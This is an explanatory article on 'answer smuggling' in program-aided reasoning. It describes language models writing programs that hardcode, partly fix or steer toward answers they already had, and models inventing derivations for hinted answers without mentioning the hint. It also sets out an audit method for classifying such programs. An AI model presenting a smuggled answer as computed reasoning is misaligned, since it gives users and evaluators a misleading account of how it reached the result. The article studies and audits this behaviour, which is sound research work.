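# Answer smuggling in program-aided reasoning: hardcoded and reverse-engineered programs

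## How program-aided reasoning works and what it promises

In program-aided reasoning, a language model writes a program, or a set of formal statements, instead of stating the answer itself. Separate software then runs what the model wrote and prints the answer. Researchers introduced the method in 2022 and 2023, mostly for arithmetic word problems and logic puzzles, and it is still in use. For example, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) tested six models this way on four benchmarks in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*.

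Program-aided reasoning is appealing partly because language models make arithmetic mistakes that computers don't. It also seems easier to trust, because a reader can inspect the program and run it again, so the program looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. But the model may already have an answer when it starts writing, and it can put that answer into the program, which then returns it without deriving it from the question. This is answer smuggling, and running such a program gives no evidence that the answer is correct.

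### Translation and execution

In one word problem, a stationery shop sells cards in packs of 20 and envelopes in packs of 17. A customer wants the same number of each. What is the smallest number of cards she can buy?

In the translation step, the model turns these words into a program. A good one in Python might be:

```python
import math

def solution():
    cards_per_pack = 20
    envelopes_per_pack = 17
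    return math.lcm(cards_per_pack, envelopes_per_pack)
```

In the execution step, Python runs the program. The function `math.lcm` finds the least common multiple, the smallest number that both 20 and 17 divide, and returns 340 (17 packs of cards and 20 packs of envelopes). The model had to identify the question as one about a common multiple, but it did not have to calculate that multiple.

Python here is an interpreter, software that carries out a program's instructions in order. A solver instead takes a description of what a solution must satisfy and does the searching itself. For the cards, the model would declare two unknown whole numbers of packs, both at least 1, state that 20 times one equals 17 times the other, and set the solver to find the smallest case. Programmers call the solver version declarative, because it describes the solution, and the Python version imperative, because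 it gives the steps for finding it. Proof checkers, such as Lean and Isabelle, are a third kind of software. They take a finished formal proof and check that each step follows from the rules of the logic.

Interpreters, solvers and proof checkers are deterministic, at least as program-aided reasoning uses them, so the same input gives the same result. They receive only what the model wrote, not the original question.

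### The methods that introduced it

The name comes from *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), short for "program-aided language models". *PAL* builds on chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its steps in ordinary prose before it answers. A chain-of-thought prompt contains a few worked examples, each with a question, the steps and the final answer. *PAL* replaced the prose steps with Python and deleted the final answers. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The program sets `tennis_balls = 5` and `bought_balls = 2 * 3`, then adds them. The answer, 11, does not appear in the example because the interpreter computes it when the program runs.

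This is a sensible precaution against smuggling, although Gao and colleagues did not present it as one. A model that imitates the examples will write out calculations without solving them, but nothing prevents it from solving them.

PAL's lead over chain-of-thought grew when the arithmetic was harder. With Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI, PAL solved 72.0% of the grade-school math problems in the GSM8K benchmark, against 65.6% for chain-of-thought. Gao and colleagues then made a harder version by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Chain-of-thought fell to 23.1% and PAL only to 61.2%. In 16 of the 25 questions they checked, the prose steps in chain-of-thought were nearly identical for the easy and hard versions. So the model mostly still understood the problem but got the arithmetic wrong, and an interpreter can fix that kind of error.

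Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, arrived at much the same design in the same year. They argued that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting through fifty of them without a mistake, while a Python loop does all fifty correctly. For equations, their programs called SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, so the model only had to state the equation. The average gain over chain-of-thought was about 12% across eight datasets and roughly 20% on two sets of financial questions with figures in the millions.

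Chen and colleagues also found that when the prompt contained no worked examples, the model sometimes reasoned in comments, the lines starting with `#` that Python skips, instead of in code. They made the model slightly less likely to produce the `#` character, and accuracy improved a lot. The behavior looks more important now than it did then, because the model was doing some of its reasoning outside the part of the program that runs.

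PAL and Program of Thoughts aimed at better scores. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, wanted explanations that people could rely on, and they extended the design beyond Python. They named the two steps Translation and Problem Solving, and chose the formal language to suit the task:

- For math problems the model wrote Python, with comments that split the question into subquestions and quoted the words that supported each one.
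- For some questions that need several facts, it wrote Datalog, a language of facts and rules. To settle whether an apple would sink in water, the program records a density for each and tests whether the apple's is higher.
- For a robot's household chores, it wrote a goal in PDDL, a language for planning problems, and a planner worked out the actions.

They also wrote a small engine for family relationships, which derives "grandson" from "son" and "daughter".

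The question about the apple gives no densities, so the model supplied the apple's density, 0.75, from memory and wrote it into the program as a fact. The Datalog engine then compared it with the density of water. This is not cheating, since the question cannot be answered without outside knowledge. But even in the original design, some of the program's facts came from the model rather than the question, and the engine could not check them.

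Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *LOGIC-LM*, took the design to logic puzzles, where the model describes the problem and leaves the whole of the reasoning to a solver. The translation can be very direct. "The blue book is to the right of the yellow book" becomes `blue_book > yellow_book`, with each book's position a number from 1 to 5. Pan and colleagues used four solvers for different types of puzzle:

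| Type of problem | What the model writes | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction from facts and rules | Logic-programming clauses | Pyke |
| First-order logic | Premises and a conclusion | Prover9 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Variables, their possible values, constraints | python-constraint |
| Analytical reasoning | Constraints and a query | Z3 |

Over five datasets they reported an average improvement of 39.2% over asking the model directly and 18.4% over chain-of-thought.

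### From Codex to reasoning models

OpenAI withdrew the Codex model behind most of these results in March 2023, and the accuracy figures are weak evidence about current systems. The results established the division of labor and showed that it helped models that were bad at calculating.

One experiment from the period shows how much those models depended on the second step. Lyu and colleagues removed the solver and had Codex generate the answer itself after writing its program. Accuracy fell by 50.8 percentage points on GSM8K, 22.9 on a set of date questions and 19.4 on the family relationships. It rose by 2.9 on the robot chores, perhaps because the program there already spells out most of the plan. So on most math problems, Codex could write a program that produced the right answer but could not give that answer without the solver, which left it little to smuggle into the program.

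Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, point out that the program is now often written by a reasoning model, which produces a long text of working, called the reasoning trace, before its reply. An answer that the model states in the trace before any program runs is the trace answer. On the cards problem, the model might note in its trace that 20 and 17 have no common factor, multiply them to get 340, check the result, and only then begin on the Python. By that point it no longer needs a program to find the answer. It may still write one that computes the answer from scratch, but researchers who score only the output will not notice whether it does.

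### Two meanings of "faithful"

People trust program-aided reasoning in large part because it is described as "faithful", a word researchers use in two ways. Lyu and colleagues distinguish the two in a footnote.

In interpretability research, an explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. An explanation can be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, without being faithful. In text generation research, a translation or summary is faithful if it keeps the meaning of its source. Faithfulness to a source text is far easier to check, because the source can be read, while the process inside a model is usually unknown.

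A program can be faithful both to how the model got its answer, as stated reasoning, and to the question, as a translation. If the model had typed 27 instead of 17 in the cards program, the translation would be unfaithful and the answer wrong, but the program would still show exactly where the wrong answer came from.

Lyu and colleagues were after the first meaning. They objected that nothing in chain-of-thought ties the final answer to the steps before it. In their example, John has 13 Lego sets, sells some at $15 each, buys 8 video games at $20 each and has $5 left, and the question is how many sets he still has. The model's steps deal only with money and end at a total of $200, but its final answer is 0. That number doesn't follow from the steps, and it is also wrong. The games and the leftover $5 come to $165, the price of 11 sets, so he still has 2. This mismatch cannot occur if the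 answer is whatever the program prints, so they claim that the program is "guaranteed to provide a faithful explanation of how the final answer is produced". In an earlier version of the abstract, they went further and called the method "a faithful-by-construction framework". The published abstract drops that phrase but keeps the guarantee.

The paper limits its claim to interpretability. A footnote in the introduction says the claim does not cover the process of generating the program, and the limitations section acknowledges that "the Translation stage is still opaque". The paper also distinguishes faithfulness from correctness. In one of its examples, the model correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's conquests, but the program it wrote listed Afghanistan and India as countries in Pakistan. The answer was faithful because it followed from the program, even though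 the program was nonsense.

Pan and colleagues wrote that the reasoning is "guaranteed to be faithful as long as the problem formulation is correct". Their guarantee covers the process from question to answer, so it requires the question to be translated correctly. Lyu and colleagues' guarantee covers only the step from program to answer, and it holds even if the program is wrong. Gao and colleagues gave a milder version of Pan and colleagues' condition, writing that Python will do any computation accurately "given the correctly generated program".

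The condition is important, and the methods do little to enforce it. Logic-LM has a repair loop, in which the solver's error messages go back to the model and the model corrects its formulation. This catches statements that the solver cannot run. If the model writes `blue_book < yellow_book` by mistake, the solver runs it and returns no error message. Later work keeps the condition and raises the same concern. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) reduces reasoning to deterministic solving only in what it calls an idealized setting, where the translation contains no ambiguity or error. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists brittle translation among the basic weaknesses of solver-based methods, since a small translation error can severely damage the result. It describes one response, in which the model translates the question several times and a majority vote is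 taken over the solver's answers.

All of this assumes that the model translates the question into a program, even if it makes mistakes. In answer smuggling, the model may not have translated the question at all.

### Two programs that print 340

The cards problem comes from Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow (2025), in *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics*, who print the program that StarCoder2, an open code-writing model, produced for it. Without its one comment, it reads:

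```python
def solution():
    cards_per_pack = 20
    envelopes_per_pack = 17
    lcm = 340
    result = lcm
    return result
```

The comment sits just above `lcm = 340` and gives 340 as the least common multiple of 20 and 17. Python skips it.

This is a hardcoded program, meaning that it prints an answer it does not compute. Like the program at the start of the section, it copies the two numbers from the question under the same names and has a variable called `lcm`, but it never uses the two numbers. The model typed in the value of `lcm`, and the remaining lines return it. The example also shows that smuggling does not require a reasoning model that writes thousands of words of working. StarCoder2 is an ordinary code model, and a single comment was enough for numbers this small.

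Both programs run without error and print the correct answer, 340. The guarantee from Lyu and colleagues holds for both in the narrow sense that each answer is the result of executing the program. But Python computed the common multiple only in the first program; in the second, it printed a number the model had already computed or recalled.

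## What running a program does and does not establish

The case for calling program-aided reasoning faithful comes down to a short argument:

1. The answer is whatever the program prints.
2. Execution is deterministic, so the same program always prints the same thing.
3. So the answer follows from the program.
4. The program expresses the model's reasoning about the question.
5. So anyone who reads the program sees the reasoning behind the answer.

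Statements 1 to 3 are true of both programs that print 340, but they would also be true of a program that printed 12 for every question. Statement 4 matters most, and it is false of StarCoder2's hardcoded program, which contains only the result of the reasoning.

Running the program does not test statement 4. Python has no access to the question or the model, so the same code runs identically whether the model started from 20 and 17 or from 340.

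Statement 4 also combines the claim that the program derives the answer from the question with the claim that the model reached its own answer the same way. If a reasoning model has already found 340 in its trace, a program that calls `math.lcm` still derives 340 and supports the answer, but it is not a record of how the model first found it. That difference matters to someone studying how the model reasons, but not to someone who only wants to know how many cards to buy.

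There is good reason to expect models to write reasoning to fit an answer they already have. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that when researchers put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint, models often invent a derivation that leads to it and do not mention the hint. Those derivations were in prose, but the same kind of model writes the programs and could do the same in Python.

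Checking that the steps are correct does not show that the model used them to get its answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that a model could also produce correct steps and a correct answer by going straight from the question to the answer and supplying steps that played no part in reaching it. In program-aided reasoning, the answer does come from running the program, but this does not show that the model derived the program from the question rather than from an answer it already had.

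### Inferring faithfulness from a correct answer

Some researchers treat a correct output as proof that the reasoning was faithful. In *Fact*, Gao, Yao and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind PAL, wanted to improve models that answer questions about images. They had GPT-3.5-turbo write Python programs that call vision tools, ran the programs and kept those whose output matched the known answer. They then converted the record of each run into a prose explanation and trained other models on the explanations. They justified this by saying that a program-based explanation that "accurately produces the correct answer guarantees the fidelity of its reasoning process".

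A program can return the correct answer without working it out correctly. Suppose the question is how many dogs are in a picture, and the correct answer is 2. A filter that keeps only programs with correct answers will pass a program that finds the dogs and counts them. It will also pass `return 2`, and a program that counts the people by mistake, if there happen to be two of them. The filter is useful for removing programs with wrong answers from the training data, but it cannot distinguish between these three.

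Lyu and colleagues had already published evidence that a correct answer does not establish correct reasoning. They showed crowdworkers programs that had printed correct answers and asked whether the reasoning was also correct. The workers judged more than 90% of the programs fully correct for math problems, sports questions and robot chores, but only 66.7% for StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that each need several facts. When Lyu and colleagues reviewed the workers' complaints, they found only 8.3% of those about StrategyQA mistaken. Because each StrategyQA question has only two possible answers, a bad program often prints the right one by luck.

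In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) advised against using known correct answers to test faithfulness, because an explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. They also warned against trusting a method just because its designers built it to be interpretable: "Inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise." Lyu and colleagues cite this paper for their definition of faithfulness.

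In the same paper, Jacovi and Goldberg say they think it is too easy to refute an explanation method with a counterexample, since every method will fail on some input. They would rather know how faithful a method is on a given task, or even on a single input. By that standard, `lcm = 340` does not refute program-aided reasoning, but it does mean each program needs checking.

Later papers often skip the check. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists Faithful Chain-of-Thought and Logic-LM among the methods that enhance faithfulness, and says their drawback is that syntax errors can break them. *Lie to Me* (2026) says symbolic translation "sidesteps the faithfulness problem" on structured tasks.

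*A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026) presents ARGOS, a system that adds commonsense clauses to a logic problem for a solver to use. To compare its faithfulness with that of chain-of-thought, the researchers read the chain-of-thought reasoning behind correct answers. Where ARGOS had used its solver, they checked only the added clauses, because the reasoning "must be beyond reproach as it is executed by a solver". ARGOS scored 85% and chain-of-thought 72%. Checking the clauses will catch false ones, but not a true clause that the model picked because it led to an answer the model already had.

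### The same problem in highlight models

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, made essentially the same objection about select-then-predict models, three years before Faithful Chain-of-Thought. These models classify a text in two stages. A selector highlights some of the words, and a predictor receives only those words and decides, for example, whether a review is positive. Researchers accepted the highlighted words as a faithful explanation because they were provably the predictor's only input. The phrase "faithful by construction" was already in use in this literature.

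However, the selector can make the decision before the predictor does. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a long, mixed review of a plastic book holder, which is sturdy but overpriced and has clamps that fall off. The selector highlights a single word, "nice", and the predictor answers "positive". Although the predictor saw only that word, the selector must already have weighed up the review to choose it, and the highlight doesn't show how. They conclude that select-then-predict "may implicitly become a 'predict-select-predict' chain". Answer smuggling has the same structure, with a language model as the selector, a program as the highlight and Python as the predictor.

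A selector could also encode its decision in its choice of words to highlight, for example by highlighting words near the start of a text for one class and near the end for another. To test whether this was possible with real models, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the highlighted words. On IMDB movie reviews, it correctly predicted one model's decisions 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. They note that this does not prove the predictor used the positions.

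Programs are easier to audit in this respect. The Python interpreter is not a trained model and cannot learn a private code, so a smuggled answer has to be in the source code, where a reader has some chance of finding it. `lcm = 340` is easy to spot. A program that searches in an order chosen to reach a known answer is harder to spot, and is closer to the case of "nice".

Jacovi and Goldberg divide an explanation into causal attribution, which is the account of what happened, and social attribution, which is the purpose that people read into it. Readers take a highlight for a summary that the decision was based on, and that can be wrong even when the causal account is right. They also mention neural module networks, which answer questions by assembling named building blocks into a graph. Earlier critics called these graphs unfaithful when a block did not do what its name suggested. The variable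 name `lcm` in StarCoder2's program likewise suggests a calculation that the program never performs.

Their remedy is to have the model decide openly from the full text, select words that support the decision, and then verify that the predictor reaches the same decision from those words alone. The selected words are then presented as evidence for a decision already made. A model could use programs similarly, stating its answer first and then writing a program to check it. However, a constant program that returns the stated answer would pass the check automatically, so the remedy works only if the program has to compute something.

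### How much a run should change a reader's confidence

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang et al., 2026) treats the result of an execution as evidence about a solution. A result should shift belief according to how likely it was under each possibility. The paper presents this as an idealization, not a description of what models compute, but it is also a good way for readers to interpret a run.

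Suppose the model states in its trace that the answer is 340, and the reader expects it to be right about such questions 80% of the time. The odds that 340 is correct are then 4 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the odds after the program prints 340:

```
odds after = odds before × P(prints 340, if 340 is right)
                           ------------------------------
                           P(prints 340, if 340 is wrong)
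```

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. A program that consists of the constant 340 prints 340 whether or not 340 is right, so both probabilities are 1 and their ratio is 1. The odds stay at 4 to 1 no matter how many times the program runs. As a probability, the reader's belief after the run is (0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1), which is still 0.8.

An independent program, one that computes the answer from the question's data under all its constraints, could have printed something else. The table compares the constant program with two such programs, using invented probabilities:

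| Program | Prints 340 if right | Prints 340 if wrong | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Independent, often repeats the trace's errors | 0.90 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Independent, rarely repeats them | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 0.99 |

Results from Amonkar and colleagues suggest that the middle row is not too pessimistic. They found that 37 of 84 independent programs (44%) printed the same wrong answer as the trace. So even a program that actually computes its answer can be fairly weak evidence, presumably because a model that misreads the question in its trace will often misread it in the program too. Such a program can still provide evidence against the answer, which the constant program cannot. If the program in the middle row printed a number other than 340, belief in 340 would fall from 0.8 to about 0.42.

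A reader who sees only the output cannot tell which kind of program produced it and has to average over the possibilities. If half the programs were constants and the other half were like the middle row, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.3 and belief would rise only to 0.84. Smuggling therefore also weakens the evidence from good programs for anyone who doesn't read them. The effect is small if constant programs are rare.

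Learning that a program only returns a constant may change a reader's confidence in its answer, even though running the program should not. Amonkar and colleagues could check the trace answers behind 45 hardcoded programs, and 19 of them (42%) were wrong. Across all the complete trace answers they could check, no model was wrong more than 13% of the time. But most of the hardcoded programs came from one model on one scheduling benchmark, so the gap may reflect the benchmark's difficulty rather than hardcoding.

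### Three objections

The constant program did cause the printed answer, as defenders of the guarantee can fairly say. If the model had typed 341, Python would have printed 341. Anyone who reads the program can also see that the answer was typed in. The program is a true explanation of the output, but it has almost no content because it doesn't show why 20 and 17 give 340. Jacovi and Goldberg list disputing a decision among the uses of an explanation. A customer who thinks the answer should be 680 would find nothing to dispute in the constant program, but with the other program she could dispute the pack sizes or whether the question calls for the least common multiple.

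A program can legitimately use facts the model recalls, as the apple program does, provided the recalled fact is a premise and not the answer itself. Anyone can look up the density of an apple without first deciding whether apples sink, and the program then uses that number to work out the answer. If the model had written `apple_sinks = False`, the program would have nothing left to work out. The conclusion might still be correct, but all the support for it would come from the model's memory.

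*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) was an early paper to raise the concern that a model given a question and relevant text may answer from what it learned in training instead of reasoning from the text. The answer alone doesn't show which it did.

When a question mostly tests knowledge, a program's premises are harder to distinguish from its answer. Lyu and colleagues remark that many StrategyQA questions are hard because of the facts they require rather than the reasoning, which makes the benefit of a solver less obvious. If one recalled fact nearly settles the question, a successful run is little evidence that the answer is correct, and the fact itself needs checking.

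How a program gets its answer matters even to users who care only whether the answer is correct. They need the program only if they don't already know the answer, and then the run has to be evidence for it. The way a program gets its answer also affects how often it is correct. Amonkar and colleagues found that when the trace answer was wrong, none of the 19 hardcoded programs was correct, compared with 32% of the 84 independent ones. When the trace answer was right, all 26 hardcoded programs passed. A benchmark that scores outputs would give those 26 full marks, although the programs would be useless if the shop changed its pack sizes.

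### Certificates and explanations

The best objection is that a validator can separately check whether an output satisfies the problem's constraints, whatever produced it. For a scheduling problem, it can compare the proposed meeting time with everyone's calendar. If correct answers always pass and wrong ones pass one time in twenty, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises belief that the answer is correct from 0.8 to almost 0.99. This check also works on the output of a hardcoded program.

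A validator would work just as well if the model had stated its answer in a sentence and written no program, so all of the added confidence comes from the validator. Where a good validator exists, answer smuggling therefore does little harm to the user's confidence in the answer.

The validator also has to check every condition in the question. Dividing 340 by 20 and by 17 shows that it is a common multiple, but 680 passes that test too. To confirm that 340 is the smallest common multiple, the validator must also rule out the sixteen smaller multiples of 20, which is easy. For many word problems, the only obvious way to check an answer is to solve the problem again. Amonkar and colleagues warn that systems that skip validation may act on answers that no solver checked.

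A passed check is evidence that an answer is right, wherever it came from. It is no substitute for an explanation of how the answer was produced, nor is an explanation a substitute for a check. Lyu and colleagues' Karachi program shows how its answer was produced but gives no good reason to believe it. When a hardcoded answer passes a thorough validator, there is good reason to believe the answer, but the program doesn't show how it was produced.

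*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes a stricter sense in which solvers can issue certificates. When a solver finds that no assignment of values satisfies a formula, it can produce a proof that separate software checks. But the proof shows only that the formula can't be satisfied, and the model wrote the formula. Suppose the question is whether a piece of software always obeys some safety rule. The model should write a formula that describes a violation, and if the solver finds that the formula can't be satisfied, the rule holds. A model that starts from the answer that the rule holds could instead write just "x is true" and "x is false". The solver would correctly report that nothing satisfies both, and its proof would pass every check.

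Huang and Deng count a formalization as faithful if it gives the same verdict as the formula the user intended. By that definition, the two contradictory lines are faithful whenever the rule holds. The definition suits their purpose of tracking whether the final answer is correct. It also allows a formalization with a valid certificate to count as faithful even if it contains nothing about the software.

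In *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning*, the solver gives answers that software can verify but no reasoning that a person could read, so a separate procedure builds an explanation from the verified program. It works backward from the question to the rules that could settle it, and forward from the known facts. The explanation shows why the conclusion follows from the formal statements, but not how the model chose those statements.

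A certificate doesn't cover the sentence that the user reads, either. Pan and colleagues used fixed rules to turn some solver results back into prose and a language model for others. Huang and Deng point out that a model doing this can misreport a result that the solver got right.

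## Classifying a program by where its answer comes from

An auditor judging what a run contributes must find out which parts of the answer the program computes and which parts the model wrote in. Amonkar and colleagues sort programs into four classes on this basis. A hardcoded program computes none of its answer, and an independent program computes all of it from the question's data. A partly fixed program computes an answer, but its source contains decisions the model had already solved for. A steered program searches, but the model chose the search's order, objective or tiebreak so that it returns an answer the model had already reached.

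A small seating problem illustrates the classes. Ann, Bob and Cy must sit in chairs 1 to 3, numbered from left to right. Ann must sit somewhere to the left of Bob, and Cy can't have chair 1. Two seatings satisfy both rules: Ann 1, Bob 2, Cy 3; and Ann 1, Bob 3, Cy 2.

### Four programs for one seating problem

Suppose the model reasons in its trace that Ann sits in chair 1, Bob in chair 3 and Cy in chair 2. It could then write any of the following programs, each of which prints the chairs of Ann, Bob and Cy in that order.

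Hardcoded:

```python
print(1, 3, 2)
```

Partly fixed:

```python
from itertools import permutations

bob = 3
for ann, cy in permutations([1, 2]):
    if ann < bob and cy != 1:
        print(ann, bob, cy)
        break
```

Steered:

```python
from itertools import permutations

for ann, bob, cy in permutations([1, 3, 2]):
    if ann < bob and cy != 1:
        print(ann, bob, cy)
        break
```

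Independent:

```python
from itertools import permutations

for ann, bob, cy in permutations([1, 2, 3]):
    if ann < bob and cy != 1:
        print(ann, bob, cy)
        break
```

The function `permutations` produces every ordering of a list, starting with the list in its given order. The steered program therefore tests the trace answer first and stops there, because that answer satisfies both rules. The independent program differs only in the order of three numbers. It prints 1 2 3, which is different from the trace answer but also correct.

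The classes behave differently when the trace is wrong. Suppose the trace missed the rule about Cy and ended with Ann 2, Bob 3, Cy 1. The hardcoded program would print that. A partly fixed program with `ann = 2` would find no valid seating and print nothing, while one with `bob = 3` would still print a valid seating, because Bob has chair 3 in one of them. A steered program would try 2 3 1 first, reject it, and then print 1 2 3. Amonkar and colleagues call steering harmless for this reason, although they had only two steered programs with a wrong trace answer, both of which printed a correct one.

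Some hardcoding is harder to spot than a single `print`. Amonkar and colleagues had a language model assign the labels, and its instructions include two such forms. In one, the program gives the Z3 solver all the right constraints but then ignores the solver's result. In the other, the program is written in the planning language PDDL and uses a step counter to allow only one sequence of actions, so the planner has no choices to make.

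### Solving and reading

This scheme classifies a program by whether the model had to solve the problem to reach a decision. A program can still be independent if the model made decisions in the trace without solving the problem. For example, if a question mentions that someone would rather not meet on Tuesday, a program that excludes Tuesday is independent, because the model got that from reading the question. A program that misstates a rule can also be independent. Amonkar and colleagues treat this as a formalization error, since the model didn't take the mistake from an answer.

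By the same test, writing a correct deduction into a program makes it partly fixed. In the seating problem, Ann has to be in chair 1, since Cy can't sit there and Bob needs someone to his left. A program that starts with `ann = 1` loses no solutions, but neither rule states that Ann is in chair 1, so the model made that deduction, not Python.

The published examples come from a benchmark about planning a day of meetings across San Francisco. In the hardcoded example, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, calculated in its trace that leaving Nob Hill at 10:58 and traveling for 17 minutes would mean arriving at the Presidio at 11:15. The program prints the finished itinerary as four sentences. In the partly fixed example, the same model chose to visit Barbara in Pacific Heights, and the program adds 7 minutes of travel and a 60-minute meeting to a 9:00 start. The program computes the times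 but doesn't test any other plan. The published code also doesn't check that Barbara is available, which the model had already checked in its trace.

The steered example is harder to judge. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote a program that tries every departure and meeting time and prefers the earliest. This preference is normal, and the labeling instructions exempt reasonable defaults such as "earliest slot". Amonkar and colleagues' judge labeled the program steered because the trace showed the model guessing which itinerary was "likely expected" and picking the tiebreak to match. Without that remark in the trace, the same code would count as independent. An auditor therefore can't reliably identify steering from the program alone, and even with the trace must rely on the model to state its reason for the tiebreak.

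When deciding whether a program was steered, it helps to ask whether another reasonable order or reading would have changed the output. In one scheduling problem, Frank did not want to meet after 9:30, and it was unclear whether the meeting had to start or end by then. GPT-OSS-120B concluded in its trace that 9:00 to 9:30 was the only possible slot, then wrote a program that required the meeting to end by 9:30. The judge labeled the program independent, which seems right even though this looks like steering. The day started at 9:00 and another participant was busy from 9:30, so only one slot was possible under either reading. A human reviewer overturned a steered label on another program for a similar reason. There was only one shortest plan, so the program's order of actions could not affect the result.

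### Marking a program line by line

Al-Khalili and colleagues found that people often disagreed when they gave a whole program a single label. They agreed much more when they marked each line and derived the label from the marks. Two annotators independently marked 50 programs this way and agreed on 93% of the lines and on the label of every program. The scheme has four marks:

- **Transcription:** the line copies a number or a relation from the question.
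- **Processing:** the line works toward the answer, for example by calling a library function or running a loop.
- **Inference-time computation:** the model skipped a step in the code because it had done the step itself while writing.
- **Result:** the line returns the answer or stores it in the variable that the program returns.

A line can have several marks, but comments have none. In StarCoder2's cards program from earlier, the lines with 20 and 17 are transcription, `lcm = 340` is inference-time computation, and the rest is result. No line is processing. The transcribed numbers make the program look more substantial than it is. When Al-Khalili and colleagues had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, label programs, it tended to mislabel such copied information as logic.

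Their aim was to find out whether programs use mathematical rules. To find smuggled answers, an auditor also needs to ask where each literal came from. A literal is a value typed directly into the source, such as 17. The procedure is then:

1. Start at the line that prints the answer and work backward, ignoring any line whose value never reaches it.
2. Look for each remaining literal in the question. If it isn't there, decide whether it is general knowledge or something the model had to solve this problem to get.
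3. Ask the same about each operation, and about the order and range of any search.
4. Check that every condition in the question appears in the program. The model may have left out an option because it had already ruled it out, and no mark on a line will reveal that.

A program is hardcoded if the model solved for the whole answer, and partly fixed if it solved for only some of the values or choices. If the model solved for none of them, the program is either independent or steered, and only the trace can help distinguish the two.

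This is how some of Al-Khalili and colleagues' examples come out:

| Code | What the question gives | What the model supplied | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x = 6  # lcm of 3 and 2` | 3 and 2 | The answer, 6 | Hardcoded |
| `x = 4`, `y = 8`, `math.gcd(x, y)` | Two numbers add up to 12 and one is twice the other | Both numbers | Partly fixed |
| `(total_length - difference) / 2` | Two boards total 10 and one is 2 longer | A rearranged equation | Independent |
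| `lcm = 4 * 13` | 4 and 13 | The decision to multiply | Partly fixed |

A library call is little evidence that the program solved the problem. In the program that calls `math.gcd`, Python does compute the required greatest common divisor, but most of the problem was finding the two numbers, and the model had already done that.

In the boards example, the annotators marked the line as both processing and inference-time computation, because the model did the algebra instead of passing the equations to a library. But the program contains no solved value. If the total were 20 instead of 10, the same code would correctly give 9 and 11. The model supplied a method, which is its job in program-aided reasoning.

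`lcm = 4 * 13` passes a check of its literals if the question gives both numbers. But multiplying them gives the least common multiple only because 4 and 13 have no common factor. The model established this itself and noted it in a comment, and the program never tests it. With 14 in place of 13, the program would print 56, when the right answer is 28. Al-Khalili and colleagues label this program "No Logic", their class for programs that skip the processing. That label is a little harsher than "partly fixed", but it rests on the same observation.

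An auditor always needs the question, because the program alone is sometimes not enough to classify it. Another example sets `difference = 100` and `one_number = 91` and adds them. If the question says that one number is 91 and the other is 100 more, the program is independent. If it says that two numbers differ by 100 and add up to 282, the model solved for the 91 and the program is partly fixed.

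Even the worked examples that models imitate contain solved values. PAL removed the final answers from its examples, but one, about computers that arrive each day from Monday to Thursday, contains the line `num_days = 4`, a number the question doesn't state. Counting four weekdays is too simple and easy to check to justify marking the program down, but Python wouldn't detect an off-by-one error there.

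### Comments, remembered constants and brute force

*Once Upon an Input* (Stein, Velingker et al., 2025) includes a program that does its reasoning in comments. The program is meant to count the large things that are in front of the cyan object and behind the brown ball in a picture of simple shapes from the CLEVR benchmark. It first sets two counts to zero. Its comments then list two large objects in front of the cyan one and one behind the brown ball, and the code below them sets the counts to 2 and 1. The output is 3, evidently the sum.

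This is smuggling, even though Python may have done the final addition, because all the counting took place in comments, which Python skips. Writing the reasoning down makes the program easier to check than a bare constant would be, and here it exposes the mistake. The comments list the same blue sphere twice, once for each place, so one object is in both places and the correct answer is 1. But a reader could have learned that from an ordinary paragraph of reasoning, and running the program only added an error.

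Remembered constants are harder to classify. A program can use a recalled fact such as the density of an apple, and `lcm = 340` also records a timeless fact, that the least common multiple of 20 and 17 is 340. For questions with numbers in them, it helps to ask whether the constant would stay the same if those numbers changed. An hour would still have 60 minutes, but the 340 would change, so it is a smuggled answer whether the model recalled it or worked it out.

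Brute-force search is not smuggling. Al-Khalili and colleagues class it as "ungrounded", alongside programs with no logic, because trying every value uses no mathematical insight. That is reasonable for measuring how well a model knows mathematics. For an auditor, though, a program that checks every possibility against every rule is close to ideal. The independent seating program is a brute-force search.

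The range of the search needs checking, however. A loop that looks for a common multiple of 20 and 17 from 1 upward establishes that 340 is the smallest. A loop over `range(330, 350)` never tests the smaller numbers, and it finds 340 only because the range was already set roughly around the answer. With `range(670, 690)`, the program would report 680 instead. Both programs with narrow ranges are partly fixed.

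### Facts from images and rules a language cannot express

Python can't see the picture in the CLEVR question, so the model has to supply facts about it. Stein and colleagues' method, PIPS (Per-Instance Program Synthesis), has the model list these facts separately from the code. For this picture, the model listed the color, material, shape, size and x and y coordinates of five objects. A function then counted the objects that met the conditions and returned 1, the correct answer.

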